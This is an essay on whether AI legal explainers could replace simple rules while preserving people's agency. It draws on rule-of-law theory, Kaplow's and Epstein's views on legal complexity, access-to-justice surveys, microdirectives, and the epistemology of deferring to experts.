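# AI explainers in place of simple rules: can people keep their agency under rules too complex to learn?

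## Why it matters that people can understand the rules they live under

An AI explainer is an assistant that tells people how a body of rules applies to them, such as how much tax a family will owe or whether a new job will end its housing benefit. General-purpose chatbots already answer such questions, and their spread reopens an old argument about law. Lawyers and philosophers have long held that people can run their own lives only under rules they can know in advance. Some conclude that the rules should be simple enough for an ordinary person to learn and apply without help. If everyone had an explainer, lawmakers might no longer need to keep rules simple for that reason. They could make rules as complex as the subject requires and rely on explainers to tell people what the rules mean for them.

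The value at stake is agency, a person's ability to steer their own future by choices whose consequences they can foresee.

### Law as a setting for people's own plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) makes the case for understandable rules that bears most directly on AI. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, used to think it absurd that judges follow earlier decisions even where they now know better, a doctrine called stare decisis. He took it for reverence towards the past, and no engineer treats an earlier engineer's design as binding. A rationale that lawyers call jurisprudence constante changed his mind. People sign contracts and choose how to act based on how they expect courts to apply the law, so a court that kept improving the law case by case would upset plans they had already made. On this view, a judge's role is to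 keep the law predictable so that people can improve their own lives, rather than to perfect the world.

Yudkowsky then applies the idea to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Such a system could help people individually, watching each life and adjusting how it turns out. He worries that the help may be so strong that it cuts the link between what people choose and what they get, or that people may rely on it so fully that they stop exerting themselves, as some heirs to large trust funds do. Human helpers seldom go that far, because they cannot foresee or control enough of another person's life. A machine that could forecast someone's earnings to the dollar and top them up, as in his thought experiment about a $250 gift, would leave much less room for that person's own choices to affect the result.

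Yudkowsky bases his alternative on a comparison with gravity. People know that gravity has no exceptions, so they learn how it works and design their aeroplanes accordingly, rather than praying to it to spare them. A superintelligence might therefore help best by giving the world improved rules that are "stable and understandable enough" for people to use, and otherwise staying out of their affairs. He accepts that some other form of help may be better, but treats this one as the minimum that any rival proposal has to match.

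Yudkowsky had sketched the idea before. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagined a small set of background rules that people could learn "in reasonable time", and thought that such a future would be easier to comprehend than any modern legal system. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he pictured a superintelligence that sets up better rules and then recedes, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", though he added that programmers must not build this preference of his into the machine. In the 2004 text, he said he meant rules like the regularities of nature, such as the fact that people age and die, not legal regulations, and he called the details guesses. That limits how much the proposal can prove about law, since nobody can break a law of nature, no official has to apply it, and no legislature amends it.

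In a note added to *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky nevertheless applies his test to legislation and gives modern legal systems a low fail, because no single human mind can know all the regulations, let alone plan around them. A lawyer who did nothing else might be able to memorise the regulations that apply to them personally, but Yudkowsky doubts it. A comment under the essay, evidently also his, proposes that a constitution limit the entire law to what one person can read in a month while sleeping eight hours every night.

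His readers found such a standard hard to meet. One proposed a tax code of about a page, with a schedule of brackets and a short list of deductions. Another hoped that each higher rate would apply only to income above its threshold, since otherwise the dollar that brought a person to $40,000 would cost $2,000 in tax. A further reader pointed out that brackets already apply rates only to the income above each threshold. Someone else predicted that the deductions a legislature would actually pass would not fit on the page. The Earned Income Tax Credit, an American subsidy for low-paid workers, takes several pages alone, and the code would still have to define income. The most basic objection came from a reader who suspected that good rules might have to be so intricate that they "effectively require intelligence", in which case people could not use them as they use gravity.

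### The same demand in legal philosophy

Legal philosophers made the same demand as Yudkowsky decades earlier, without AI in mind. They discuss it under the name of the rule of law, the ideal that people in authority should exercise power within settled public norms rather than as they please. *The Rule of Law and its Limits* divides this ideal into two requirements, that governments should guide conduct by law and that the law should be capable of guiding it. Scholars have written mostly about what the second requires.

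Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, drew up the best-known answer in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He named eight requirements for enacted rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) sets out along with the later debate:

1. Generality: rules address kinds of people and conduct, not named individuals.
2. Publicity: lawmakers make the rules known.
3. Prospectivity: rules govern acts that come after them.
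4. Clarity: people can understand what the rules ask.
5. Consistency: rules do not contradict one another.
6. Practicability: people are able to do what the rules require.
7. Stability: rules do not change too often.
8. Congruence: officials act as the published rules declare.

Clarity is the only one of Fuller's requirements for law that directly concerns understanding, but several others support it, because people who are to follow a rule must be able to find it, make sense of it and rely on it. Fuller based the requirements on respect for people's power to govern themselves. An official who judges people by secret or retroactive rules, or orders them to do the impossible, shows indifference to that power.

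In 1977, Joseph Raz started from the premise that law must be capable of guiding behaviour, "however inefficiently", to be law at all (quoted in *A Conversation on the Rule of Law*, 2025). A legal system can meet this minimum and still guide people badly. Raz compared the rule of law to sharpness in a knife, which is a virtue whatever the knife is used for, so a perfectly understandable law may still be wicked. He nonetheless connected the rule of law with dignity, because predictable law treats people as able to plan their future. According to a review in Jotwell, in 2019 he revised his earlier account, which held that the rule of law was essentially a negative value that limits dangers created by law itself.

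The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek valued fixed rules chiefly because they let people plan. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he asked governments to announce their rules beforehand, so that people could foresee with fair certainty how officials would use their coercive powers and plan accordingly. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he came very close to Yudkowsky's comparison with gravity. He argued that someone who uses a ruler's rules for his own purposes, much as he might use a law of nature, is hardly subject to the ruler's will, provided that the ruler does not know of him or his circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the 1944 version overly simplistic, and Hayek certainly used it to argue against government intervention in the economy. But a defender of the welfare state can still accept the point about planning, since people who depend on public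 benefits have at least as much reason as others to want to foresee what an office will do.

James Madison warned about unreadable law in *The Federalist 62* (1788), which defended the proposed United States Senate. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but scholars generally attribute it to Madison.) Madison feared a legislature whose members and laws changed with every election. He argued that choosing their lawmakers would do people little good if the laws were "so voluminous that they cannot be read", too incoherent to understand, or so changeable that nobody who knew the law today could guess tomorrow's. In his view, each new regulation of commerce or revenue profits the few who watch for it and can trace its consequences, at everyone else's expense. Merchants avoid new ventures because a later law may forbid them before they are complete. He thought people would eventually lose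 their attachment to the government itself.

Simplicity has also had critics in this tradition. Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French theorist of the separation of powers, thought that despots tend to have very simple laws and apply them abruptly, whereas intricate law and careful procedure protect people's property and honour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also concedes that much modern law is necessarily technical and that lay people will often need professional advice. Some theorists add that there must be a competent profession to give this advice, and that its members must be able to get a reliable picture of the law. This concession matters for the argument about AI because, if the rule of law allows citizens to learn their legal position from a lawyer, it never strictly required that each person be able to learn the rules unaided, and Yudkowsky's one-month limit is stricter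 than what many legal philosophers require.

### Three uses of knowing the rules

Whether advice is enough depends on what people want the knowledge for. Take an invented example of a family with two small children. One parent works full time, and the other, who works part time, can take on ten extra hours a week for $200. Income tax takes $40 of the extra pay, and a child benefit that shrinks as earnings rise falls by $60. The new income also puts the family over the limit for subsidised childcare, which costs it another $70 a week. The family keeps $30, or $3 an hour. If the parent took on only seven extra hours, the family would stay under the limit and keep $70.

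The parent wants to know this before answering the employer. Yudkowsky and Hayek mainly have in mind people planning their own lives, and for that the family may need little more than a forecast of each option it is weighing. If the figures are correct, the parent can choose well without knowing which regulation sets the childcare limit. But someone has to think of asking about the seven-hour option, and a parent who knows there is a limit is more likely to do so.

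Suppose the parent takes the seven hours, and half a year later the benefits office demands $900 back because, it claims, the family went over the limit. To contest the decision, the family needs a different kind of knowledge. It needs to know which rule the office applied and to which facts, whether the office counted a single holiday payment as regular earnings, and whether it was entitled to. Even if the family knows that its own total is $900 lower, it has no argument until someone shows where the office went wrong. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is concerned with this side of the law when he asks for a list of procedural principles to match Fuller's formal ones. He is thinking of detainees whose lawyers clamoured for hearings at which they could confront the evidence and argue for release. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, people facing a serious loss should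 have an impartial tribunal, counsel, a chance to argue about how the rules bear on the evidence, and reasons that respond to what they argued. With a right to counsel, the family still needs an argument but does not have to build it alone.

The last use of understanding the rules is to judge whether they are good. The family's own figures are a start in deciding whether a parent should keep $30 out of $200, but other families gain from the same limit, which may exist to save places for the poorest or to hold down the cost of the scheme. A voter who wants to keep or abolish the limit needs some grasp of its purpose and its effect on people in other circumstances, which a calculation about one household does not provide. Madison's remark about elected lawmakers applies here, because citizens who cannot understand what their representatives have enacted are poorly placed to reward or punish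 them for it.

### What makes a rule hard to know

People call rules complex for several unrelated reasons. Madison and Yudkowsky complain of length, which is the easiest to count but a poor guide to complexity. In *Measuring the Complexity of the Law*, Katz and Bommarito (2013) observe that earlier empirical research had used only simple measures of size, such as the number of pages in a bill. They propose a measure based on how people acquire knowledge from a text, which covers the law's structure, its language and how provisions depend on one another. They use it to rank the titles of the United States Code, the compilation of federal statutes. Complexity, they write, "taxes cognition" and makes poor decisions more likely; needless complexity also draws skilled people into compliance work. A code of ten thousand pages might be harmless if each page concerned a different trade and everyone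 knew which page was theirs. The family in the example needs only a few paragraphs of the benefit regulations, but has trouble knowing which ones and what other provisions they depend on.

Finding the relevant rules still leaves the problem of computational complexity, which here means difficulty in the calculation (computer scientists use the phrase for something else). The tax rate, the shrinking benefit and the childcare limit are each easy to state. Together they make take-home income rise with each extra hour of work, drop at the childcare limit and then rise again, a pattern few people could work out in their heads. Software can do this calculation once someone has entered the facts, as tax software already does.

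Vagueness is a different problem, because the text contains no answer to compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed. If the childcare scheme pays for "reasonable" travelling time, the parent has to guess what an official will count as reasonable. Hayek thought one could write a history of the rule of law's decline by tracing the spread of such formulas through legislation. Lawmakers use them because circumstances vary and they prefer to trust the judgment of people on the spot. A vague standard can even be easier to live under than a precise one. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* pointed out that judges reason in ways that are very complicated in absolute terms, but that other people can predict them by reasoning similarly. People therefore find judges simpler, the commenter argued, than Maxwell's equations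 of electromagnetism, which take far less information to write down. On this view, how complex a rule is depends on the kind of mind trying to understand it.

Frequent rule changes make it hard to plan, even for someone who fully understands the current rules. If the government resets the childcare limit every spring, the parent can calculate this year's pay exactly and still not know whether to accept a two-year contract. Madison's merchant has the same problem, because he may know the current law thoroughly but has no assurance that it will last. Even a good explanation of existing rules can't give him that assurance, though one that reached everybody at once might reduce the profit that Madison saw a few people making from changes in the law.

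Most of the work on AI that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys is about governments and courts that use algorithms to make decisions. The question about explainers concerns the people who have to live with those decisions. No large legal system comes close to meeting Yudkowsky's one-month standard, partly because of provisions such as childcare subsidies and tax credits, which are meant to help people who would find them hard to follow. If people cannot learn the rules they live under, is it enough for each person to have an explainer?

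## The argument that an explainer can replace simplicity

The case for answering yes has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have agency under a body of rules only if they can foresee what the rules will do to their options.
2. It makes no difference whether they carry that foresight in their heads or get it on request.
3. AI can supply it to everyone, accurately and cheaply.
4. Complex rules fit individual cases better than simple ones do.
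5. So complex rules with explainers preserve agency and give better results than simple rules would.

Yudkowsky and Hayek wanted people to be able to predict the law and plan around it. A defender of explainers shares that aim but sees simplicity as only one way to achieve it, with the drawback that a rule short enough to remember has to ignore differences between cases. With an accurate explainer, the parent who may take on ten extra hours of work learns within seconds that seven hours would pay better than ten, and the government can go on reserving subsidised childcare for families under an income limit. A rule that needed no explainer, such as a free childcare place for every child, would cost the government more or spread the same money more thinly.

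### How each premise could fail

Premise 1, that agency requires foresight, is hard to deny, but the conclusion also requires that complex rules threaten agency only by making consequences hard to foresee. That would be false if people also need some grasp of the reasons behind the rules, as they do when they contest a decision or judge whether a rule is good. A defender can restrict the proposal to planning, or ask explainers to give reasons along with forecasts. The second option works only if people who receive reasons come to understand the rule.

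Ordinary legal practice supports premise 2, that foresight on request is good enough, since the rule-of-law tradition accepts that people may learn their legal position from a lawyer. The premise fails if knowing a rule helps people in a way that being able to ask about it does not. One likely way is that knowing a rule prompts people to ask about it. *How K&L Gates And NC Legal Aid Use AI To Share Legal Info* (Poggio 2026) describes a working explainer, the chatbot of Legal Aid of North Carolina, whose users sometimes do not know how to phrase their question. Someone may type only that they are being kicked out and ask what to do, and the chatbot can match the message to the right area of law because the person already knows that something is wrong. A parent who has never heard of the childcare limit would not send a message about it. An explainer could instead monitor people's affairs and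 warn them unasked, perhaps even through microdirectives, which are instructions that software computes for one person in one situation. But then the design of the software would also determine which options people notice.

Premise 3 makes separate claims about coverage, accuracy and price. If lawmakers made the rules more complex because an explainer existed, anyone it didn't reach would be worse off. The explainer need not be perfectly accurate, and how much error people can tolerate depends on how much a mistake harms them as well as on measured error rates. A service that is free to its users still takes someone's time or money. Poggio reports that lawyers from the firm K&L Gates work on the North Carolina chatbot without charge, devising questions that users might ask and checking its answers against the source material. The developers also have to keep updating its knowledge base.

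Premise 4 is probably false as a generalisation. Driesen (2015), in *Complexity and Simplicity in Law*, argues that complexity has no fixed relationship to a law's costs or benefits, and a complicated rule's exceptions may result from lobbying. The argument needs only the weaker claim that on many subjects some complex rule does better than any simple one, and that lawmakers can find and will enact it. (Personalised law, under which legal duties themselves vary from person to person, is the extreme case of fitting law to circumstances.) Even the weaker claim fails if lawmakers do not know enough to draw the right distinctions, or have their own reasons to draw different ones.

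### Kaplow's model of optimal complexity

Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, worked out when finer legal distinctions are worth the added burden. He presents the formal model in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (1995) and explains the reasoning in plain words in his encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997). He uses "complexity" mainly to mean how finely the law distinguishes between kinds of conduct.

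Suppose a regulator charges one penalty for releasing any of several pollutants and sets it at the average harm they do. Firms release too much of the worst pollutants, because the penalty is lower than the damage, and give up some nearly harmless activities, because the penalty is higher than the damage. Separate penalties for each pollutant correct both problems, but the government spends more on drafting the rules, courts spend more on applying them, and firms spend more on finding out which penalties they face.

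Kaplow predicts who will pay to find out what penalty an act carries. People with little to gain from the act give it up without finding out, even though it might have carried no penalty. People with a great deal to gain go ahead without finding out, and may regret it if the penalty turns out to be heavy. People in between pay for the information and use it to decide whether to act.

Widespread ignorance of a rule therefore need not count against it. Most drivers do not know the detailed rules on routes for hazardous cargo, but this does little damage because they rarely or never carry any, and the hauliers who carry it regularly have good reason to study the rules. High spending on compliance may mean that, for many people, the distinction in the rule decides whether an act is worth doing, so Kaplow does not regard such spending as proof that rules are too complex.

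An invented example illustrates what an explainer could add. Suppose an act is worth 40 to the person considering it, and is equally likely to be harmless or to do harm of 100 to others. Under a simple rule, the authority fines every such act 50, the average harm. The fine exceeds the act's value, so nobody acts and the gain is 0. Under a complex rule, the authority fines only harmful acts, at 100. Someone who acts without inquiring still faces an average fine of 50, so they do better to abstain. Someone who pays c to learn whether their act is harmful will act only if it is harmless, which happens half the time, so their average gain is 20 − c.

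If finding out costs 30, as it might with a lawyer, a person who inquires loses 10 on average. So nobody inquires or acts, and drafting the finer rule has achieved nothing. If an explainer cuts the cost to 1, the person gains 19 on average. Because the fine for a harmful act equals the harm, this is also the net gain to society.

Now suppose that the explainer errs with probability e on harmless and harmful acts alike. Correctly clearing a harmless act brings in 40, which adds 20(1 − e) to the average. Wrongly clearing a harmful act brings in 40 but costs 100, a net loss of 60, which subtracts 30e. After the fee of 1, the average gain is 20(1 − e) − 30e − 1, or 19 − 50e, which reaches zero at e = 0.38.

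| Rule and source of information | What people do | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, fine of 50 for every act | Nobody acts | 0 |
| Complex rule, advice costs 30 | Nobody asks and nobody acts | 0 |
| Complex rule, explainer costs 1 and never errs | People act if the act is harmless | 19 |
| Complex rule, explainer costs 1 and errs 10% of the time | People act if the explainer clears the act | 14 |
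| Complex rule, explainer costs 1 and errs 38% of the time | People act if the explainer clears the act | 0 |

The 38% error rate at which the gain disappears depends on the figures chosen. If the harm and the fine were 1,000 instead of 100, it would be 3.8%. The average also doesn't show how errors affect individuals. Of 1,000 people who consult the explainer that errs 10% of the time, about 50 give up harmless acts. About 50 others are told they are safe, then do harm of 100 each and are fined for it.

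Low fees matter most to people who would stay uninformed if fees were high. With a fine of 100 for harmful acts and a perfect explainer, advice at a cost of c is worth buying for anyone who values the act at between 2c and 100 − 2c. That range is 20 to 80 if advice costs 10, and 2 to 98 if it costs 1. If advice costs 25 or more, nobody gains by buying it. Kaplow's two uninformed groups, the people who give up the act without asking and the people who act and risk the fine, nearly disappear when advice is almost free.

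Cheap legal advice does not remove every cost in the model. Kaplow also counts what people spend on learning about their own activity, for instance by testing the chemical content of a discharge. If 25 of the 30 in the example goes to a laboratory test and only 5 to legal advice, people with a free explainer would still have to pay 25, so they would still have no reason to inquire. The authority also has to establish which acts were harmful. With a perfect explainer half the people act, so if each check costs the authority 38, checking uses up the whole gain of 19.

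Kaplow built his analysis for laws that steer conduct, such as environmental and criminal law, and warns that tax and benefit rules work differently. Fine distinctions in a tax code mostly serve to share burdens fairly and to limit the damage that taxes do to incentives. When an office decides who is eligible for a benefit, it applies the precise rule itself, so it may matter less whether applicants learned the details beforehand. The childcare limit can direct places to the poorest families even if no parent predicted it. That is a good result by the model's standard, but it doesn't help a parent who has to tell an employer how many hours to expect.

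The model measures outcomes and leaves out agency. In the example, the simple rule and the complex rule with expensive advice both produce a gain of 0, even though only people under the simple rule are choosing based on consequences they can foresee. They know what the fine will be and decide against the act because it is not worth 50 to them. Under the complex rule, people decide against it because finding out whether they would have to pay anything costs too much. A machine that physically prevented every harmful act, at a cost of 1 per person, would also score the same in the model as a perfect explainer.

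Kaplow's model therefore supports the claim about better results, but the claim about agency still depends on premises 1 and 2. Under the simple rule, people could foresee the consequences of an act that was never worth doing. Under the complex rule with a good explainer, half of them have an option worth 40. A defender could argue that if agency includes having worthwhile options to choose between, well-explained complexity could increase it.

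### Epstein's case for simple rules

The American law professor Richard Epstein doubts that lawmakers can be trusted to draw fine distinctions. In *Simple Rules for a Complex World* (1995), he argued that a complex society needs simple law, and proposed to base the legal order on a handful of principles. Under these principles, people own themselves, and whoever first takes possession of an unowned thing owns it. People exchange goods and labour by consent, and anyone who aggresses against another's person or property must pay compensation. In an emergency people may use someone else's property, and a government that takes property must pay for it. In a critical review, *Libertarianism With a Twist* (1996), Feldman counts one more rule, that money for redistribution must come from general taxes on the group that votes for it.

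The economist Donald Boudreaux illustrates the approach with employment law in an admiring 1997 review, which appears in Cafe Hayek's *Southern Economic Journal Review of Richard Epstein's Simple Rules for a Complex World* (2022). Epstein would let employers hire any adult on any terms that both sides accept. Some employees would then bargain for higher pay and fewer benefits and others for the reverse, and Boudreaux expects each to do better than under a law that prescribes one package for all. This directly challenges premise 4, because a simple rule fits individual cases closely by letting the people involved set their own terms. The challenge depends on employees having real bargaining power. Boudreaux concedes that one could make a case for detailed regulation if employers generally had an unbreakable hold over workers, but he believes labour markets are reasonably competitive.

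Epstein also argues, in a passage reproduced on the Cato Institute's page for *Simple Rules for a Complex World*, that complexity tends to shift decisions to outsiders, who know too little and use what they do know for their own ends, at a cost to society. Epstein (2006), in *The Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, argues that traditional rules of thumb often settle private disputes better than administrative expertise. Examples include giving one claim absolute priority over another, judging conduct by its outcome instead of the care someone took, and dividing a loss by a simple proportion. But he finds matters more complex where the government itself acts, which would include the family's taxes and benefits, and his remedy there is mostly to divide power and limit officials' discretion. Epstein (2023), in *A Modern Defense of Simple Rules for a Complex World*, claims only that simple rules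 do better in most situations.

An explainer does not correct a badly drawn rule. Suppose the explainer in the example is perfect, but lawmakers have put acts in the wrong class with probability m. People act whenever the rule classes their act as harmless, pay no fine, and gain 19 on average whatever m is. The harm falls on others and reduces the total gain to 19 − 50m, which again reaches zero at m = 0.38. Users have no reason to complain about these errors, whereas they would if the explainer wrongly cleared an act and they had to pay the fine.

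AI might help lawmakers draw better distinctions, but *Has Machine Learning Rendered Simple Rules Obsolete?* concludes that Epstein's case still stands. It gives three obstacles, from least to most serious: the data may not exist; people change their behaviour when policy changes, so patterns seen under the old policy mislead (economists call this the Lucas critique); and people may have no incentive to reveal what they know. This argument is about AI that designs rules, so it bears on premise 4 but does not address how well AI can explain rules that humans have made.

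Epstein's supporters and Kaplow also differ over what happens when people try to get round the law. Boudreaux's review on Cafe Hayek describes a spiral in which people evade central directions and the government adds rules to stop them, until ordinary citizens can no longer understand the rules. Kaplow allows that greater complexity can sometimes reduce costs in tax law. If it discourages people from devising convoluted schemes, they may spend less in total on learning the rules and avoiding them. Both accounts are plausible, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether a legislature should add rules to prevent avoidance.

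Even if Epstein is right about lawmakers, people would still need help to apply his rules. He measures simplicity by the cost of compliance, but Feldman objects that many people would instead call a rule simple if ordinary citizens could understand it and anticipate how police and courts would apply it. Terms such as "possession" and "market value" look clear but are hard to apply, and courts have put great effort into deciding what counts as necessity or as aggression against property. By Epstein's measure, an explainer could make a rule simpler by reducing the cost of finding out what to do, but it would not reduce the cost of doing it. An employer who understands a minimum-wage law perfectly still has to pay the wage, and Epstein has this kind of obstacle to private aims in mind when he calls a rule complex.

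Simple public law also leaves people much to work out between themselves. Boudreaux praises simple legal rules for leading to complex social arrangements. A worker could learn Epstein's employment rule in a minute, but would then have to compare contracts that differed in pay, notice, sick leave and pension. Kaplow notes that his analysis of precision applies to contracts too. The worker might want an explainer for the contracts as much as the parent wants one for the benefit rules.

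### What people have now

The usual alternative to an AI explainer is complex law with no adviser, because legislatures are not offering most people simple rules instead. A fair test of the proposal has to start with that comparison.

The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money for civil legal aid in the United States, commissioned a survey of about 5,000 adults for *The Justice Gap Report* (2022). Of those who had not sought legal help for at least one problem, 46% cited concerns about cost, and 53% of low-income Americans doubted that they could find a lawyer they could afford. *LSC says $2 billion needed to address low-income Americans' unmet civil legal needs*, a later statement by the corporation, reports that low-income people received no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. That figure includes some people who had an adviser. But free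 help is plainly scarce, because the organisations that the corporation funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask. In 2026, a family of four is eligible only if its income is at most $41,250.

England and Wales appear to do better, though the figures are harder to interpret. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* (2026) reports that around 32% of adults with a legal problem get no professional support. New Law Journal's *Legal needs not being met* (2024) cites a survey for the same regulator in which almost a third of people had an issue that nobody had adequately resolved. A person can have a lawyer and an unresolved problem, or settle a problem without a lawyer, so 32% is only a rough guide to how many people lack an adviser. The World Justice Project estimates that 1.4 billion people worldwide have unmet civil justice needs.

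Surveys of this kind count problems that people know they have. The parent who turns down extra work for fear of losing childcare has no dispute with anyone, so may never appear in them. If so, the surveys understate how often people plan without knowing the rules, which is the situation that most concerned Yudkowsky and Hayek.

People have started to use AI to fill the gap. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI for advice* (2026) reports a survey of 3,287 people across the United Kingdom by the British legal charity and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had discussed it with a chatbot. Only 6% relied on AI alone. Users were less likely than non-users to have had help from a solicitor or barrister, and somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline.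 Some wanted a chatbot to explain what their own lawyer had written to them. So people already use explainers both alongside human advice and in place of it.

Human advisers alone are unlikely to meet the demand for legal help. Legal Aid of North Carolina has fewer than 200 lawyers, and according to Poggio its hotline at one point received over 300,000 calls a year, or more than 1,500 per lawyer. A chatbot that works at any hour and in several languages can answer some of those callers' questions, even if only the easier ones.

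Under Premise 3, everyone would have an explainer, but current use falls well short of that. In the JUSTICE survey, chatbot users were more likely to be young, male and employed, and the researchers warn that AI may lower barriers for some people while raising them for others. The Legal Services Board found almost no standards written for consumer-facing legal AI. In its survey of 1,000 adults, 70% expected AI to make legal services easier to use, but respondents also insisted on a minimum guarantee of accuracy and on redress for any harm. People who get bad advice from a chatbot may not have the established way to complain that a regulated solicitor's clients have.

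In *The Advisory Function of Law* (2015), written before chatbots were good enough to advise people, the legal scholar Reid Kress Weisbord proposed dealing with complex law by supplying advice. He observes that many critics have called for simpler law but political inertia has defeated them. He would have the law identify the transactions in which ignorance and mistakes often harm people, and then offer guidance through new channels of information, "bridge rules" and procedures that technology makes easier. People would not have to master the law, and the underlying rules would generally stay in place. He works out the idea in detail for wealth transfer law, which governs how people pass their property on to others.

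Weisbord wants to add advice to law that nobody has managed to simplify. The argument for explainers goes further, because it would let lawmakers make rules more complex whenever advice is available. Figures on unmet need support Weisbord's proposal much better than they support this argument. An explainer that is right nine times out of ten can be a great improvement for a tenant who has nobody to ask, but that does not justify replacing a rule the tenant already understands with one that only the explainer can interpret. The tenant could use the old rule without help, so the new rule would have to fit cases well enough to make up for the explainer's mistakes.

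## Being told, being given reasons, and understanding

Premise 2 is that foresight on request is as good as foresight people carry in their heads. That depends on what people get when they ask. An explainer can tell the parent in the earlier example to take seven extra hours rather than ten. It can also give the reason, which is that ten hours would put the family's income over the limit for subsidised childcare. Or it can give the parent understanding, meaning the ability to work out what would follow if the facts were different.

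Suppose, for example, that the family loses its childcare subsidy, worth $70, once the extra pay exceeds $150 a week. Tax and the shrinking child benefit also take half of every extra dollar.

| Extra work per week | Extra pay | What the family keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours at $20 | $140 | $70 |
| 10 hours at $20 | $200 | $30 |
| 15 hours at $20 | $300 | $80 |
| 7 hours at $25 | $175 | $17.50 |
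| 6 hours at $25 | $150 | $75 |

If the employer raises the wage to $25, a parent who has only the instruction keeps working seven hours, and the family is $52.50 a week worse off than before the raise. A parent who knows the reason may realise that a raise could matter and ask again. One who understands the rules can work out that six hours is now the better choice, and that fifteen hours would have been better than seven at the old wage. People can ask an explainer again at any time, but they do so only if they suspect that the answer has changed.

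Still, instructions alone are often enough. A driver in an unfamiliar city follows satellite navigation turn by turn. A taxpayer learns from her software that she owes $3,200 and pays it without knowing how the program calculated it. Few people would say either has lost control of their life.

### Law that consists only of instructions

*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) describes a form of law that would reach people purely as instructions. Lawmakers now choose between a precise rule, such as a numerical speed limit, and a vague standard that adapts to circumstances. Casey and Niblett expect technology to make this choice unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called microdirectives, for all possible situations. When a citizen faced a legal choice, a machine would send the command for that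 situation. In one of Casey and Niblett's examples, quoted in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* (Eliot, 2020), a driver receives a limit of 51.2 miles an hour.

An explainer describes a rule that exists separately, so a court can check the explanation against the rule and find it wrong. A microdirective is itself the law for that person at that moment, so it cannot misstate the rule, although it may serve the lawmakers' goal badly.

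The driver with a limit of 51.2 knows exactly how to comply, but she gets the command only when she faces the choice. If she has to decide today whether to promise a customer a delivery by noon tomorrow, she needs to know tomorrow's limit, which may depend on tomorrow's rain. Hayek wanted governments to announce their rules beforehand for this reason. Microdirectives alone would guide each act perfectly but leave people unable to plan. Premise 2 therefore needs an explainer that can also answer "what if" questions about situations that have not yet arisen.

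Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI and Microdirectives*, are more worried about people who want to challenge a command. They imagine a system so complex that even its designers cannot explain how it interprets the law, and ask how a defendant could find and analyse every microdirective relevant to the case. Their closest present-day example is the takedown notice under American copyright law, which software sends automatically in enormous numbers. But the recipient can either remove the material or show that it does not infringe copyright, so the notice is more than a bare instruction. Much of their worry also comes from surveillance and automatic prosecution, which are not involved when an explainer only advises its user.

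The legal philosopher Shiffrin (2010) gives a different reason not to reduce law to finished commands. She argues that the vagueness of standards, which writers on law usually treat as a defect, can lead citizens to deliberate morally and to engage with the law as members of a democracy. A driver who must keep to a "reasonable" speed has to think about the cyclist ahead and the school on the corner, but she can obey a limit of 51.2 on the dashboard without thinking about either. The argument is weaker for much of tax and benefit law. A parent who adds up taper rates by hand is not deliberating morally, so she loses nothing of moral value if software does the sum.

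### When it is rational to defer

The taxpayer who pays $3,200 because her software says she owes it is showing deference, which means accepting an adviser's conclusion without being able to assess the reasons for it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defends this as rational. His layman has not done the research behind an expert's belief and might never be able to. He cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not understand it. But he can have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, and Hardwig thinks that is enough. Hardwig himself, for example, believes that relativity physics is correct, but after a losing struggle with freshman calculus he suspects that he could never follow the evidence for it.

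Hardwig argues that the alternative would be absurd. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If beliefs were rational only when their holders could check them, individuals would become less rational as their culture learned more. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. It is sensible to ask other experts whether an expert is any good, but this only lengthens the chain of people one depends on. Hardwig concludes that a layman cannot rationally refuse to defer to those he acknowledges as experts.

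On this argument, both the driver and the taxpayer are rational, provided they have good grounds for trusting their software. The driver gets such grounds quickly, because she soon finds out whether she has arrived. The taxpayer may never discover that she missed a deduction and paid too much. Hardwig bases trust in experts on evidence of their sustained inquiry, and he accepts that people can't rationally defer to experts if they have no way of finding out who the experts are. A fluent answer from an explainer is not evidence of inquiry, so its users need other grounds for trust, such as published tests of how often it is right.

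Hardwig is defending beliefs, and he admits that the expert's authority undermines the layman's intellectual autonomy. One of his footnotes shows when this matters. If one expert has evidence for a claim and another has evidence against it, a layman who believes the claim only because the first expert does has no evidence of his own to answer the second expert's. The family would be in this position if its only answer to the benefits office's demand for $900 were that its explainer had reached a different total.

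### Understanding as a set of abilities

Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, sets a higher standard than Hardwig because she asks about understanding rather than rational belief. In her view, people who understand why something is true can follow someone else's explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ. People can acquire knowledge by accepting what a reliable person tells them, but being told something does not by itself give them these abilities.

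By this standard, the taxpayer knows what she owes but does not understand why. If the program adds that freelance work pushed part of her income into a higher bracket, she can repeat that explanation but may still be unable to say what she would owe if she turned down the next job. The driver is in a similar position when her device reports a crash on the bridge. She can infer that her evening trip over it may be slow, but cannot choose another crossing unless she knows something about the city.

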